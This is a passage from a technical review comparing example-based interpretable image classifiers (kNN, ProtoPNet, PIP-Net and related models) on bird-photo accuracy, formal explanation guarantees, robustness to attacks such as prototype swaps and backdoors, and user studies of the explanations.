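A fixed number of prototypes may not cover every variant of a class. Suppose the males, females and juveniles of a species look different, and each needs a prototype for the head, the wing and the breast. That uses nine of the species' ten prototypes. If only one of the 30 training photographs shows a juvenile, that photograph contributes only a thirtieth of the species' cluster cost, so training may not produce even one prototype for juveniles.

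The kNN classifier stores the juvenile's photograph, but that isn't enough, because the photograph supplies only one of the 20 votes when a new juvenile comes in. The other 19 must come from photographs that resemble the new juvenile less. With k = 1, the stored photograph could decide the label by itself, but so could a mislabelled one.

A small learned set is also harder to update than the kNN classifier's list of photographs. In ProtoPNet, a new photograph has no effect until the developer projects the prototypes again or retrains the network, and a new species needs new prototypes and new weights.

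### Keeping a chosen subset of whole cases

A classifier can also keep whole training examples but only some of them. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, choose the examples by drawing a ball of fixed radius around each one they might keep. An example covers everything inside its ball. They look for the set that minimises

U + W + λK

where U is the number of training examples that no kept example of their own class covers, W is the number of times a kept example covers an example of another class, and K is the number kept. The constant λ is the price of keeping one more. They usually set it to 1/n for n training examples, so that K only decides between sets that are otherwise equally good.

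Finding the best set exactly is too slow for large datasets, so their preferred method adds one example at a time. The gain from adding an example is the number of its own class that it newly covers, minus the number of other classes' examples that it covers, minus λ. Suppose one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow covers 12 others of its species and three Brewer's sparrows, for a gain of about 9. A second covers eight of its species and no others, for a gain of about 8. The method picks the first photograph. If six of the eight are also among the 12, the second photograph's gain then drops to about 2. The method stops when no example has a positive gain. The classifier then gives each input the label of the nearest kept example.

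Bien and Tibshirani tested their method on 7,291 small images of handwritten digits. The first example it chose, a 1, covered 986 of the 1,005 training images of that digit and four images of other digits. The most accurate version kept only seven 1s but 661 of the 731 2s, because handwritten 2s vary much more than 1s. It misclassified 2.49% of the 2,007 test images, compared with 3.09% when the classifier kept every training image. The difference is about 12 images, and Bien and Tibshirani note that the 2.49% is slightly optimistic because they chose the radius that did best on the test images.

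This most accurate version kept 3,372 examples, 46% of the training set. After the first 458, each added example covered only itself. A λ above 1 would have excluded them, but the test error kept falling as λ decreased. A set of a few hundred examples, which a person could reasonably look through, was less accurate.

Older methods of shrinking a training set tend to keep examples near the boundary between classes, since those determine where the label changes. Bien and Tibshirani's method tends to select typical examples surrounded by their own class. For the two sparrows, a boundary method would keep the photographs that are hardest to tell apart. These help the classifier but would mislead a user who wanted to know what each species normally looks like.

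Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical examples are rarely enough to convey complex data. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both prototypes and "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. The criticisms are meant to help people understand the data. For a species with 27 adults and three juveniles in its training photographs, the prototypes might all be adults and a criticism might be a juvenile. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of examples differ, based on the average similarities within and between them. Kim and colleagues found that a nearest-prototype classifier using their method was competitive with classifiers using other selection methods.

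### Accuracy across the two families

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compiles published results on CUB for both families of classifier. All the models in its table use a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist.

| Model | What it compares with the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Part-prototypes | 81.10% |
| PIP-Net | Part-prototypes | 82.00% |
| ProtoTree | Part-prototypes | 82.20% |
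| CHM-Corr | Whole photographs, then patches | 83.27% |
| EMD-Corr | Whole photographs, then patches | 84.98% |
| kNN | Whole photographs | 85.46% |
| ProtoPool | Part-prototypes | 85.50% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | Part-prototypes | 86.60% |
| ProtoKNN | Photographs, by their part scores | 87.00% |
| C × S | One photograph from each of ten species | 88.59% |

ST-ProtoPNet is a variant of ProtoPNet that learns some prototypes near the boundary between classes and others far from it.

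Accuracy doesn't rise with the number of stored examples. ProtoPool stores 202 prototypes and the kNN classifier stores 5,994 photographs, but the numbers of test photographs they classify correctly differ by about two out of 5,794. ProtoPNet stores almost ten times as many prototypes as ProtoPool and is less accurate. With a test set of this size, each accuracy figure has a chance error of about half a percentage point, so the kNN classifier, ProtoPool and the ordinary ResNet-50 (85.83%) are practically equal.

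C × S does best because it combines two networks. C is an ordinary classifier, which stays frozen, and S is a second network trained to predict whether two photographs show the same species. For a new photograph, the program takes C's ten most probable species and finds the nearest training photograph from each. S compares the input with each of these photographs and gives a score between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each score by C's probability for that species, and the species with the highest product becomes the label. If C gives Caspian tern 50% and elegant tern 30%, and S scores their photographs at 0.4 and 0.9, the products are 0.20 and 0.27, so the label changes from Caspian tern to elegant tern.

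S is trained on pairs that are hard for C, which match each training photograph with its nearest neighbours from its own species and with the nearest photographs from other species that C scores as probable. Choosing the other species at random instead lowered accuracy from 88.59% to 86.55%. Random pairs are often so different that S can tell them apart without learning the small details that separate similar birds.

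At decision time, C × S consults far fewer photographs than the kNN classifier does. A version of the kNN classifier that used S to compare the input with the training set reached 86.88%, less than C × S gets from ten photographs. Comparing three photographs per species instead of one raised accuracy only to 88.83%. The program still has to store the whole training set, however, because the ten photographs change with each input. It also takes about 65 milliseconds per photograph, compared with about 9 for C alone. S shows why the ranking changed but not how C arrived at its probabilities. (Nguyen and colleagues also tested how showing photographs from several probable species affects users.)

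One of their control experiments suggests that S is essential. When they ranked the ten species by cosine similarity to the nearest photograph, without S or C's probabilities, accuracy was only 60.20%. The kNN classifier reached 85.46% with the same embeddings, so a large part of its accuracy may come from taking a vote over 20 photographs. If so, using a small selected subset of photographs could reduce accuracy on CUB, since the subset might not contain enough of each species for a vote.

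### How far the figures can be compared

The PCNN table mixes results that Nguyen and colleagues measured themselves with results from other papers. ProtoPNet's 81.10% comes from the paper that introduced ST-ProtoPNet, a competing model. Different papers give very different results for ProtoPNet:

| Source | Backbone | ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Schlinge and colleagues | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 70.18% |
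| PCNN | ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist | 81.10% |
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist | 84.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | DINOv2 ViT-B | 88.47% |

These figures span 18 points for a single design, while the models in the PCNN table span only 7.5. Pretraining explains much of the 18-point spread. In the PCNN paper, an ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 62.98% on CUB, almost 23 points less than the same network pretrained on iNaturalist. The ranking of models can also differ between papers. ProtoKNN beats a part-prototype model called TesNet by 87.00% to 86.50% in the PCNN table, but Jia and colleagues report 84.9% for ProtoKNN and 86.2% for TesNet.

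Some of the figures are also too high because developers used the test photographs during training. Carmichael and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet and its derivatives were evaluated on the test set as training progressed, when separate photographs should have been used. If developers then keep the version with the best test result, its score is partly due to luck. The kNN classifier and C × S have a milder form of the same problem, at least in how their settings were chosen. For example, Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of training pairs for S based on its accuracy on test photographs.

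Schlinge and colleagues did set aside separate photographs, and their three models scored lower than in the PCNN table: 70.18% for ProtoPNet, 67.33% for ProtoPool and 74.00% for PIP-Net. The drop doesn't show how much the earlier figures were inflated, because the researchers also changed the pretraining and the training schedule and expected this to lower accuracy. The order of the models changed here too, with ProtoPool falling from first of the three to last.

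### Fewer prototypes with newer backbones

Zhu and colleagues most directly test the effect of using fewer prototypes, because they trained each model with three prototypes per species (600 in total) and with five (1,000 in total). They used DINOv2 and its predecessor, DINO. Both were pretrained without labels, DINOv2 on 142 million pictures and DINO on ImageNet alone.

| Model | DINOv2, 3 per species | DINOv2, 5 per species | DINO, 3 per species | DINO, 5 per species |
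|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88.47% | 88.16% | 75.94% | 78.91% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 86.99% | 88.14% | 71.49% | 81.74% |
| TesNet | 90.66% | 90.35% | 81.24% | 82.29% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 90.37% | 90.82% | 85.12% | 86.93% |

With DINOv2, using only three prototypes per species lowered accuracy by at most 1.15 points, and two of the models did slightly better with three. With DINO, every model lost accuracy, and Deformable ProtoPNet lost ten points. The number of prototypes seems to matter less with a better embedding.

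Duplicate prototypes may be another reason. Zhu and colleagues drew a box around the best match of each prototype and measured how much the boxes for one species overlapped. For ProtoPNet with DINOv2 and five prototypes per species, the average overlap was about 88%, so the five prototypes mostly matched the same place, and removing two would take away little evidence. AMP, the model by Jia and colleagues, ends up with about three active directions for most species. It reached 88.4% accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 87.9% for a version without the weights that allow directions to drop out.

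Neither comparison includes an ordinary kNN classifier, so they don't show how whole photographs would do with the newest backbones. The closest result is the 77.96% that Zhu and colleagues' model reached with frozen DINOv2 embeddings, but that model compares patches with 1,000 averages instead of voting among photographs. A kNN classifier should also benefit from better embeddings, as it did from the change to iNaturalist pretraining. Its storage disadvantage would shrink too, because a DINOv2 ViT-B embedding has 768 numbers for both photographs and patches. At that size, 5,994 photographs would take about 18 MB and 1,000 part-prototypes about 3 MB.

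## Whether the examples shown account for the decision

The kNN classifier shows at most five of its stored photographs, and ProtoPNet shows about ten of its 2,000 part-prototypes. The examples shown account for the label if they and their scores rule out every other label. Dasgupta and colleagues measure this in two ways. Consistency is the share of inputs with the same explanation that also receive the same label. Sufficiency is the share that receive that label among all inputs the explanation applies to, including those the system explained differently. For example, if "contains a zebra" explains the label "savannah" for one landscape, every landscape with a zebra should receive that label, even one that the system explained with "contains a baobab tree".

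### Testing a vote among whole photographs

If the explanation is the full list of 20 neighbours and their labels, the kNN classifier has a consistency of exactly 1. Two inputs with the same 20 neighbours always receive the same label, because after ranking the neighbours the classifier only counts their labels.

The display by Nguyen and colleagues, which leaves out every neighbour from another species, also has a consistency of 1, but only because the photographs reveal the label. Showing the label alone would give the same score.

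Sufficiency, which requires the examples shown to guarantee the decision, is the harder test. In the vote of nine clay-coloured sparrows, seven Brewer's sparrows and four chipping sparrows, the screen shows five of the clay-coloured sparrows. Another input could have the same five photographs among its 20 neighbours, along with nine Brewer's sparrows and six chipping sparrows, and would then be classified as a Brewer's sparrow.

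Suppose the user knows the voting rule, sees some of the 20 neighbours with their labels, and assumes the worst about the others. The screen would need to show at least 11 neighbours to settle the vote, and 11 are enough only if they all belong to one species, because the nine unseen ones then can't outvote them. In the vote of nine, seven and four, no species has 11. The screen would need to show all nine clay-coloured sparrows, three Brewer's sparrows and three chipping sparrows, 15 in total, so that the five unseen votes could raise neither rival above eight. Printing the three vote counts would establish the winner just as well in far less space.

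A reader can check the vote from the counts, but not the ranking that produced it. Dasgupta and colleagues discuss this problem for the simplest case, in which the explanation is the single nearest stored example. They consider two ways to decide whether a stored example applies to an input. Under the first, it applies if it is the input's nearest stored example, which a person can check only with access to the whole store. Under the second, it applies if its distance from the input is below a fixed threshold, which takes a single calculation to check.

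Bien and Tibshirani's balls of fixed radius work like the threshold version. Their first chosen example covered 990 images, 986 of which showed the same digit as the example. If a classifier labelled all 990 correctly, the sufficiency of that example on these images would be 986/990, or 99.6%.

Measuring consistency or sufficiency on real inputs requires different inputs to share the same explanation, and hardly any two bird photographs share all 20 neighbours. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this can make measurement impossible. They construct two explanation systems that look identical on any finite sample, although one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other only 0.5. For a kNN classifier, the proof from the voting rule therefore has to replace measurement.

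Post-hoc neighbours show why a high score on these tests isn't enough. When a program searches only the predicted class for similar photographs, the consistency of the display is 1, again because the photographs carry the label, even though the network didn't use them to reach its decision. Their sufficiency could be high too, if the network usually gives the same label to other inputs near those photographs. The neighbours would then predict the label well without having caused it. Chen and colleagues similarly object that explanations based on prototypes that take no part in a model's computation are not always faithful.

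### Keeping only the highest-scoring prototypes

A direct test for part-prototypes is to delete the ones the user doesn't see and check whether the label changes. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, did this on CUB, using networks with ResNet-18 backbones. For each photograph, they kept between one and 100 of the highest-scoring prototypes and counted how often the reduced model gave the same label as the full one, whether or not that label was correct.

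ProtoPool kept only 12% of its decisions with ten prototypes and 39% with 100 of its 202 prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues plot the other models' results without printing the values, but they report that ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet kept most of their decisions with ten prototypes, while some of the other models needed more.

ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, which probably explains much of the difference. Its 200 species have 2,000 slots in total, so each of the 202 prototypes fills about ten on average. With only ten prototypes left, species have half a filled slot each on average, which leaves little to distinguish them. In ProtoPNet every prototype belongs to one species, so the ten highest-scoring prototypes can all support the same label.

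The result also depends on which prototypes remain. Keeping only the predicted species' ten prototypes would preserve nearly every ProtoPNet label, but because this removes the evidence for other species. Deletion also treats every unseen prototype as absent, although a user who sees the ten highest scores knows only that the others are no higher than the tenth.

### Finding a set that guarantees the label

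Soria and colleagues (2025) replace deletion with a worst-case calculation. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the input's latent patches, such as the scores of certain prototypes, such that every input for which the facts hold must receive the same label. In Dasgupta and colleagues' terms, its sufficiency is 1 whatever inputs occur in practice. Earlier work looked for sets of pixels with the same property, but these are hard to read, and finding them is usually too slow for large networks.

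Their example is a network with five prototypes that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It labels one photograph as follows:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

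The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the label is royal penguin. A display with only the highest-scoring prototype would show the royal's beak. It would show the same beak for a photograph with scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, whose totals are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so that photograph would be labelled emperor penguin.

The simplest search for a guaranteed set adds prototypes in order of their scores. After each addition, it gives every prototype not yet added either a score of zero or the lowest score seen so far, whichever favors the rival class more. It stops when the predicted class still wins with those scores.

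For the first penguin photograph, the search starts with the royal's beak, and each of the other scores could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, emperor gets 216 and royal 120, so the label isn't certain. The search then adds the emperor's neck patch, which scored 3, so the remaining scores can be at most 3. The worst case is now 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the label is certain and the search ends. The weak match to the emperor's neck patch completes the explanation, but the original display would have left it out.

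A second kind of search uses the geometry of the embedding. If the distance from a latent patch to one prototype is known, the triangle inequality limits its distance to every other prototype:

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

In Chen and colleagues' diagram, the patch showing the sparrow's head is about 0.138 from the prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head. If another prototype were 0.5 from that one, its distance from the patch would have to be between 0.362 and 0.638, and its score on this patch between about 1.24 and 2.15. Each added pair of a patch and a prototype narrows these ranges. Once the ranges guarantee the label, the program tries removing the pairs one by one and keeps only those needed for the guarantee. But a prototype's score is its maximum over all 49 patches, so the program has to bound the distances for every patch, not just the one shown.

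### How large the guaranteed sets are

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on several datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes that the simple search needed, separately for correct and incorrect labels. Oxford Pets has photographs of pet breeds, Oxford Flowers has photographs of flower species, and CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures from ten everyday categories.

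| Dataset | Prototypes at the start of training | Needed for correct labels | Needed for incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2,000 | 217 | 352 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12 | 141 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 68 | 123 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 194 | 526 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 37 | 62 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the ten-prototype explanations ProtoPNet would give for these models are misleading. The averages don't quite support this, since a few photographs with very large sets can raise an average. On Stanford Cars, the average for correct labels is only twelve, so ten prototypes may well be enough for many of the cars.

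The ten highest-scoring prototypes can be enough to account for the decision even in the worst case. Suppose every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the others, and the ten highest scores all belong to the predicted species. Each of a rival species' ten prototypes can then score no higher than the lowest of these, so the rival's total can't exceed that of the predicted species. The large sets on CUB suggest that the highest scores usually come from several species, which is plausible because some species, such as Brewer's sparrow and the clay-coloured sparrow, look very alike.

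On CUB, the geometric search did not make the sets small enough to read. With the triangle inequality, it needed an average of 671 pairs of a patch and a prototype for correct labels. For incorrect labels, it needed all 98,000 pairs, which is the complete calculation.

Incorrect labels needed larger sets on every dataset in the table, and Soria and colleagues suggest using set size as a sign of uncertainty. But set size may add little to the probability the network already reports. When a species leads by only a small margin, the unseen scores need tighter limits, and the classifier is also more likely to be wrong.

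The guarantee is also stricter than most users need. It covers every combination of scores that the limits allow, including many that no photograph would produce. A set that fixed the label for 95% of real bird photographs could be much smaller, but the 95% would be measured on particular photographs rather than proved.

Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to models that don't use ordinary distances. On CUB, the simple search gave these averages:

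| Model | Prototypes needed | Share of the model's prototypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 16% | 83.9% |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 5% | 81.4% |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 31% | 82.5% |
| TesNet | 58 | 3% | 86.8% |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 2% | 82.7% |

A Gaussian prototype is a bell-shaped distribution in the embedding, with its own width, instead of a single point. TesNet compares directions and keeps the prototypes of one species at right angles to each other. The ProtoPNet in this table was newly trained, which may be why it needed 314 prototypes when the 2025 model needed 239 (averaged over correct and incorrect labels).

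The accuracies are within about five points of each other, while the set sizes differ by a factor of 17, so a small set doesn't have to be much less accurate. But set size varies widely between photographs. PIP-Net's standard deviation is 38, about twice its mean of 18, so some photographs need far more prototypes than the average.

The ProtoPool figure fits poorly with the deletion test. If a set of 67 prototypes guarantees the label in the worst case, the label must also survive when the unseen scores are zero. The average is 67 and the standard deviation is 44, so most decisions should survive with 100 prototypes, but Davoodi and colleagues found that only 39% did. The two groups trained their own models, and differences in training may explain the discrepancy.

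The geometric search was very slow at this scale. For ProtoPNet on CUB, the version using the triangle inequality took about three and a half minutes per photograph, and the version that encloses each patch in an ever smaller ball took about 41 minutes. Neither version finished within the time limit for TesNet or the Gaussian model. The simple search took about two seconds or less for every model.

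### Moving a match with invisible noise

All of these tests take the embedding's similarities as given. Under ordinary conditions, those similarities often make sense to a person. When Chen and colleagues looked up the patches closest to several ProtoPNet prototypes, they found that one prototype's closest patches all showed heads of black-footed albatrosses and another's all showed the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers.

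*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) tested whether a prototype still matches the same part of a photograph after someone deliberately alters the pixels. The researchers took a photograph that a ProtoPNet had labelled correctly and chose one of its highest-scoring prototypes, such as a head that matched the bird's head. A program then changed the pixels in 40 small steps to raise the prototype's score elsewhere in the photograph and lower it at the original place. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small a change for people to see.

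In one example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach after the change and gave that match a higher score than it had given the head. The researchers repeated the test on 200 photographs for each of two backbones, trying the five highest-scoring prototypes for each photograph. The match for at least one of the five moved in 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

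Training the network on deliberately altered photographs lowered these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18, and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34.

In a narrow sense, the display remains faithful after the attack. The network really does compare the stomach with the head prototype, and the score on the screen really does enter the total. What fails is the user's assumption that a high score means a visible resemblance. (Even without an attack, people often see little resemblance between a prototype and its match.)

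### A cue that the display leaves out

A second experiment did not involve an attacker. The researchers compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen CUB species as low-quality JPEG files and left the other 100 species unchanged, which could happen by accident if a dataset combines pictures from two sources. The ProtoPNet with a ResNet-18 reached 80.19% accuracy on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 44.75% on the original test photographs, which look almost the same to a person.

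The network had evidently learned to use traces of compression as evidence for the species. The display showed only that heads and wings matched well in the compressed photographs and much worse in the originals, and a user could not have told why.

Compressing half of the pictures at random during training largely removed the problem. Accuracy was 74.70% on the partly compressed test set and 76.32% on the original one. The first figure is lower than 80.19%, but the 80.19% benefited from a cue that would be absent in practice. An ordinary ProtoPNet with the same backbone reached 75.75%, so the remedy did not reduce accuracy on original photographs.

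### Classifying birds by their resemblance to cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked the prototypes instead of the input. They used ProtoViT, a part-prototype model whose backbone is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small squares. After training the model on CUB, they replaced each prototype with the most similar piece of a photograph from Stanford Cars and continued training.

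With the best of three backbones, a bird classifier that used car prototypes was 85.7% accurate, compared with 87.2% for the version with bird prototypes. Switching from bird to car prototypes lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 83.6% with the largest backbone and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. In one explanation, the main evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4. Other explanations matched blue birds to blue cars.

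A bird classifier can work with car prototypes because it uses them only as fixed reference points in the embedding. If images of two species usually lie at different distances from a headlight prototype, the last layer can learn to use that difference, just as it could with a beak prototype. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes represent parts of birds.

Anyone can tell a headlight from an eye, although Baniecki and Biecek warn that the swap is harder to notice when the patches are small. A subtler version took its prototypes from photographs of 13 kinds of bird that aren't in CUB, and accuracy with the three backbones was 85.6%, 84.2% and 79.7%. A non-expert would see birds compared with birds and have no reason to suspect that every prototype came from the wrong species.

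### Hiding the reason for a label

PIP-Net has no projection step, so this way of swapping prototypes doesn't work on it. Baniecki and Biecek instead attacked it with a backdoor, a hidden rule trained into a model. They used PIP-Nets that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The trigger was one of four small patterns in a random corner of the picture. They trained the models further to reverse the label when a trigger was present, and added a loss term to keep the embedding of the altered picture close to that of the original.

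With the most vulnerable backbone, the trigger reversed the label for 91.0% of the skin pictures and 83.6% of the X-rays. Accuracy on skin pictures without a trigger fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The marked regions often left out the trigger, and in some examples the explanations for the old and new labels differed by a single plausible prototype. When Baniecki and Biecek dropped the requirement that the explanation stay similar, the models gave more convincing but irrelevant evidence for the false label, and the success rates rose to 97.3% and 95.8%.

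In these cases, PIP-Net's weighted presence scores still add up to the class score, and the label changes only because some presence scores change. A trigger in the corner of the image can change them because a patch's embedding depends on pixels far outside the displayed box. Inspecting all the prototypes beforehand wouldn't expose the backdoor either, because none of the images that illustrate them contains a trigger.

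### Which attacks would work on whole photographs

Invisible noise should also be able to change which examples are retrieved. A program can alter the pixels of a whole photograph to move its embedding towards any stored example, just as it can for a patch. The altered pictures in DAmageNet give some evidence of this. The kNN classifier labelled fewer than 8% of them correctly, so the neighbours it retrieved must have come mostly from wrong classes. A user could often notice that a photograph of a hen had been matched with toasters, but would find it difficult to notice a mix-up between two similar sparrow species.

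The compression cue depends on how the backbone was trained. A kNN classifier with a frozen backbone cannot learn from CUB labels that compression correlates with certain species. Its embeddings may still encode compression, in which case compressed photographs would tend to retrieve one another. Averaging over 49 cells wouldn't necessarily remove this effect, because compression affects the whole picture.

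Replacing the kNN classifier's stored examples with photographs of cars would be much harder to hide. The classifier has no last layer that could learn new weights, and each stored photograph votes with its own label, so the attacker would have to relabel thousands of car photographs as birds. The user would also see five photographs of whole cars next to the photograph of a warbler.

A backdoor in the backbone could work on both kinds of classifier. An attacker could train the network to place any picture containing a trigger close to the stored examples of a chosen class. The user would then see genuine, correctly labelled photographs of that class. Baniecki and Biecek did not test retrieval, so it is unknown how reliably this attack would work.

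### Displays that account for more of the decision

PIP-Net's sets are small largely because of the design of its last layer. The layer's weights are never negative and mostly zero, and because the scores within a cell add up to 1, a prototype that scores 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for all the others in that cell. Once the explanation shows the few prototypes that are clearly present, the rest can add little to a rival class's score. Soria and colleagues recommend this design for models whose explanations need a formal guarantee. It does not protect against backdoors, since Baniecki and Biecek used PIP-Net for theirs.

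Showing the evidence for several classes also helps and requires little extra material. For the kNN classifier, the vote counts and a few photographs of the runner-up would be enough to show that a decision was close. The C × S classifier in *PCNN* makes this especially simple, because it chooses among ten species by multiplying two numbers for each. A screen with all ten photographs and both numbers for each would fully determine which species wins.

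Other proposals try to make the similarity itself easier to understand. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of the input, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches. This test is faithful because it runs the classifier itself. A caption from a vision-language model describes what that second model detects in the patch, which may not be what produced the match. Elhadri and colleagues also report that training the same part-prototype model twice can produce noticeably different prototypes, so two equally accurate models may give a user different explanations. A kNN classifier with a frozen backbone does not vary in this way because it always stores the same photographs.

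Letting a model abstain from labelling a picture is a further safeguard, but it needs testing for each model. PIP-Net can in principle do this, but when Baniecki and Biecek gave bird photographs to their skin and X-ray models, the models never abstained. A kNN classifier always returns 20 neighbours, however distant, so it would need a distance threshold to abstain.

Baniecki and Biecek favour concept bottleneck models for uses where security matters. These networks learn from labelled examples to predict named features, such as a yellow belly, and then compute the class from those features. Naming the features makes it harder for a car headlight to stand in for an eye, but the training images need labels for each feature, and the models no longer point to past examples.

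### What each unit can guarantee

With whole training examples, a user who has all 20 neighbours and their labels can repeat the vote to confirm the result. Checking that these are the nearest 20 requires the embeddings of the input and all 5,994 stored examples. For medical scans, outsiders may not have access to the stored data, and then they have to trust the ranking. However many whole photographs users see, they cannot be certain which feature the photographs share with the input.

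Part-prototypes can guarantee which scores entered the total and with what weight. For most of these models, guaranteeing the label takes more prototypes than are shown. ProtoTree is an exception because its explanation is the path through the tree, and Dasgupta and colleagues show that a decision tree has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 when its own path is the explanation. On CUB, each path has at most nine comparisons, so the tree has at most 512 leaves, or about 11 test photographs per leaf. The explanations therefore repeat often enough to check this on real pictures.

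Neither whole training examples nor part-prototypes can guarantee anything about the backbone. If invisible noise makes a head prototype match the bird's stomach, an abductive explanation of the altered photograph is still formally correct, but the label it guarantees is based on the stomach.

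## What people can do with each kind of explanation

Researchers have tested example explanations on people with several tasks, and scores can't be compared across tasks. In an accept-or-reject task, the user sees the input, the model's label and an explanation, and says whether the label is right, so guessing gives 50%. In a four-way choice task, the user sees four possible predictions for one input, each with its own explanation, and picks the right one, so guessing gives 25%. A score of 55% is therefore only slightly above chance in the first task but more than twice chance in the second. Some studies instead ask people to predict the model's label, whether or not it is correct, or to rate on a five-point scale how correct a label seems.

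Accept-or-reject scores also depend on how many of the labels are wrong. A user who accepts every label scores 50% if half of the labels are wrong and 90% if a tenth are. It is safer to look separately at the share of correct labels that users accept and the share of wrong labels that they reject.

### Choosing among four part-prototype explanations

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran the first user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, using photographs from CUB. They recruited 50 people for each combination of method and task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They hid the species names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds.

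In the four-way choice with ProtoPNet, participants saw the prototypes of each of four species beside the regions of the photograph that the model matched to them. After pilot tests, Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoPNet's display and left out most of the technical detail, such as the model's scores. Participants picked the right species 54.5% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so the average of 50 people is uncertain by about eight points in either direction.

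ProtoTree's full tree overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants saw the model's path only up to its last two branching points. At each of these, they judged whether the prototype was present in the photograph, and their two answers led to one of four final predictions. They reached the right one 33.8% of the time. If they judged each prototype equally well and independently, they were correct on about 58% of judgements (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34), compared with 50% for guessing. They understood decision trees, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly, but had difficulty seeing what the model counted as present.

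On the same task, people with GradCAM heat maps, which mark the regions that raised a class's score, scored 71.2%. All three results come from photographs that the model had labelled correctly. On photographs it had mislabelled, the GradCAM score fell to 26.4%, about chance. Kim and colleagues did not run this harder version with part-prototypes, so it is unknown whether prototypes would help people find the right species when the model is wrong.

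### Believing a wrong label

The *HIVE* experiments also included an accept-or-reject task, in which participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. The table shows how often they believed the prediction. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small image regions and displays it as a heat map.

| Explanation | Correct labels believed | Wrong labels believed | Difference |
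|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |

Participants believed most of the wrong labels, whichever of the four methods explained them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for a claim one has already been given. ProtoPNet's matches helped people somewhat to tell right labels from wrong ones, but ProtoTree's hardly helped.

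The study can't show how much the explanations raised people's belief in the labels, because no group judged the labels without seeing an explanation. Kim and colleagues left out this group because the species names were hidden, so people in it would have had nothing to judge.

### Matches that people don't see as similar

Part-prototype explanations rely on the user agreeing that two patches look alike. For ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings.

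The same study's evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker than it first appears. Kim and colleagues compared people's ratings with the rank of each match and found correlations of −0.25 in the four-way choice and −0.52 in the accept-or-reject task. Negative values here mean that the ratings agreed with the model's ranking, presumably because rank 1 is its best match. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but the reported p-values fit a calculation over just ten ranks, and with so few points even a moderate correlation can fail to reach significance.

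Davoodi and colleagues collected more judgements, also on Mechanical Turk, for models trained on CUB, Stanford Cars and a seven-class subset of ImageNet. They first asked whether a prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of the bird, car or animal. Then they showed two pairs of images, each a prototype and the region it matched, and asked whether the first pair, the second, both or neither showed similar things. In a third experiment, participants guessed which class the model had chosen.

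| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Model's labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | Not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |

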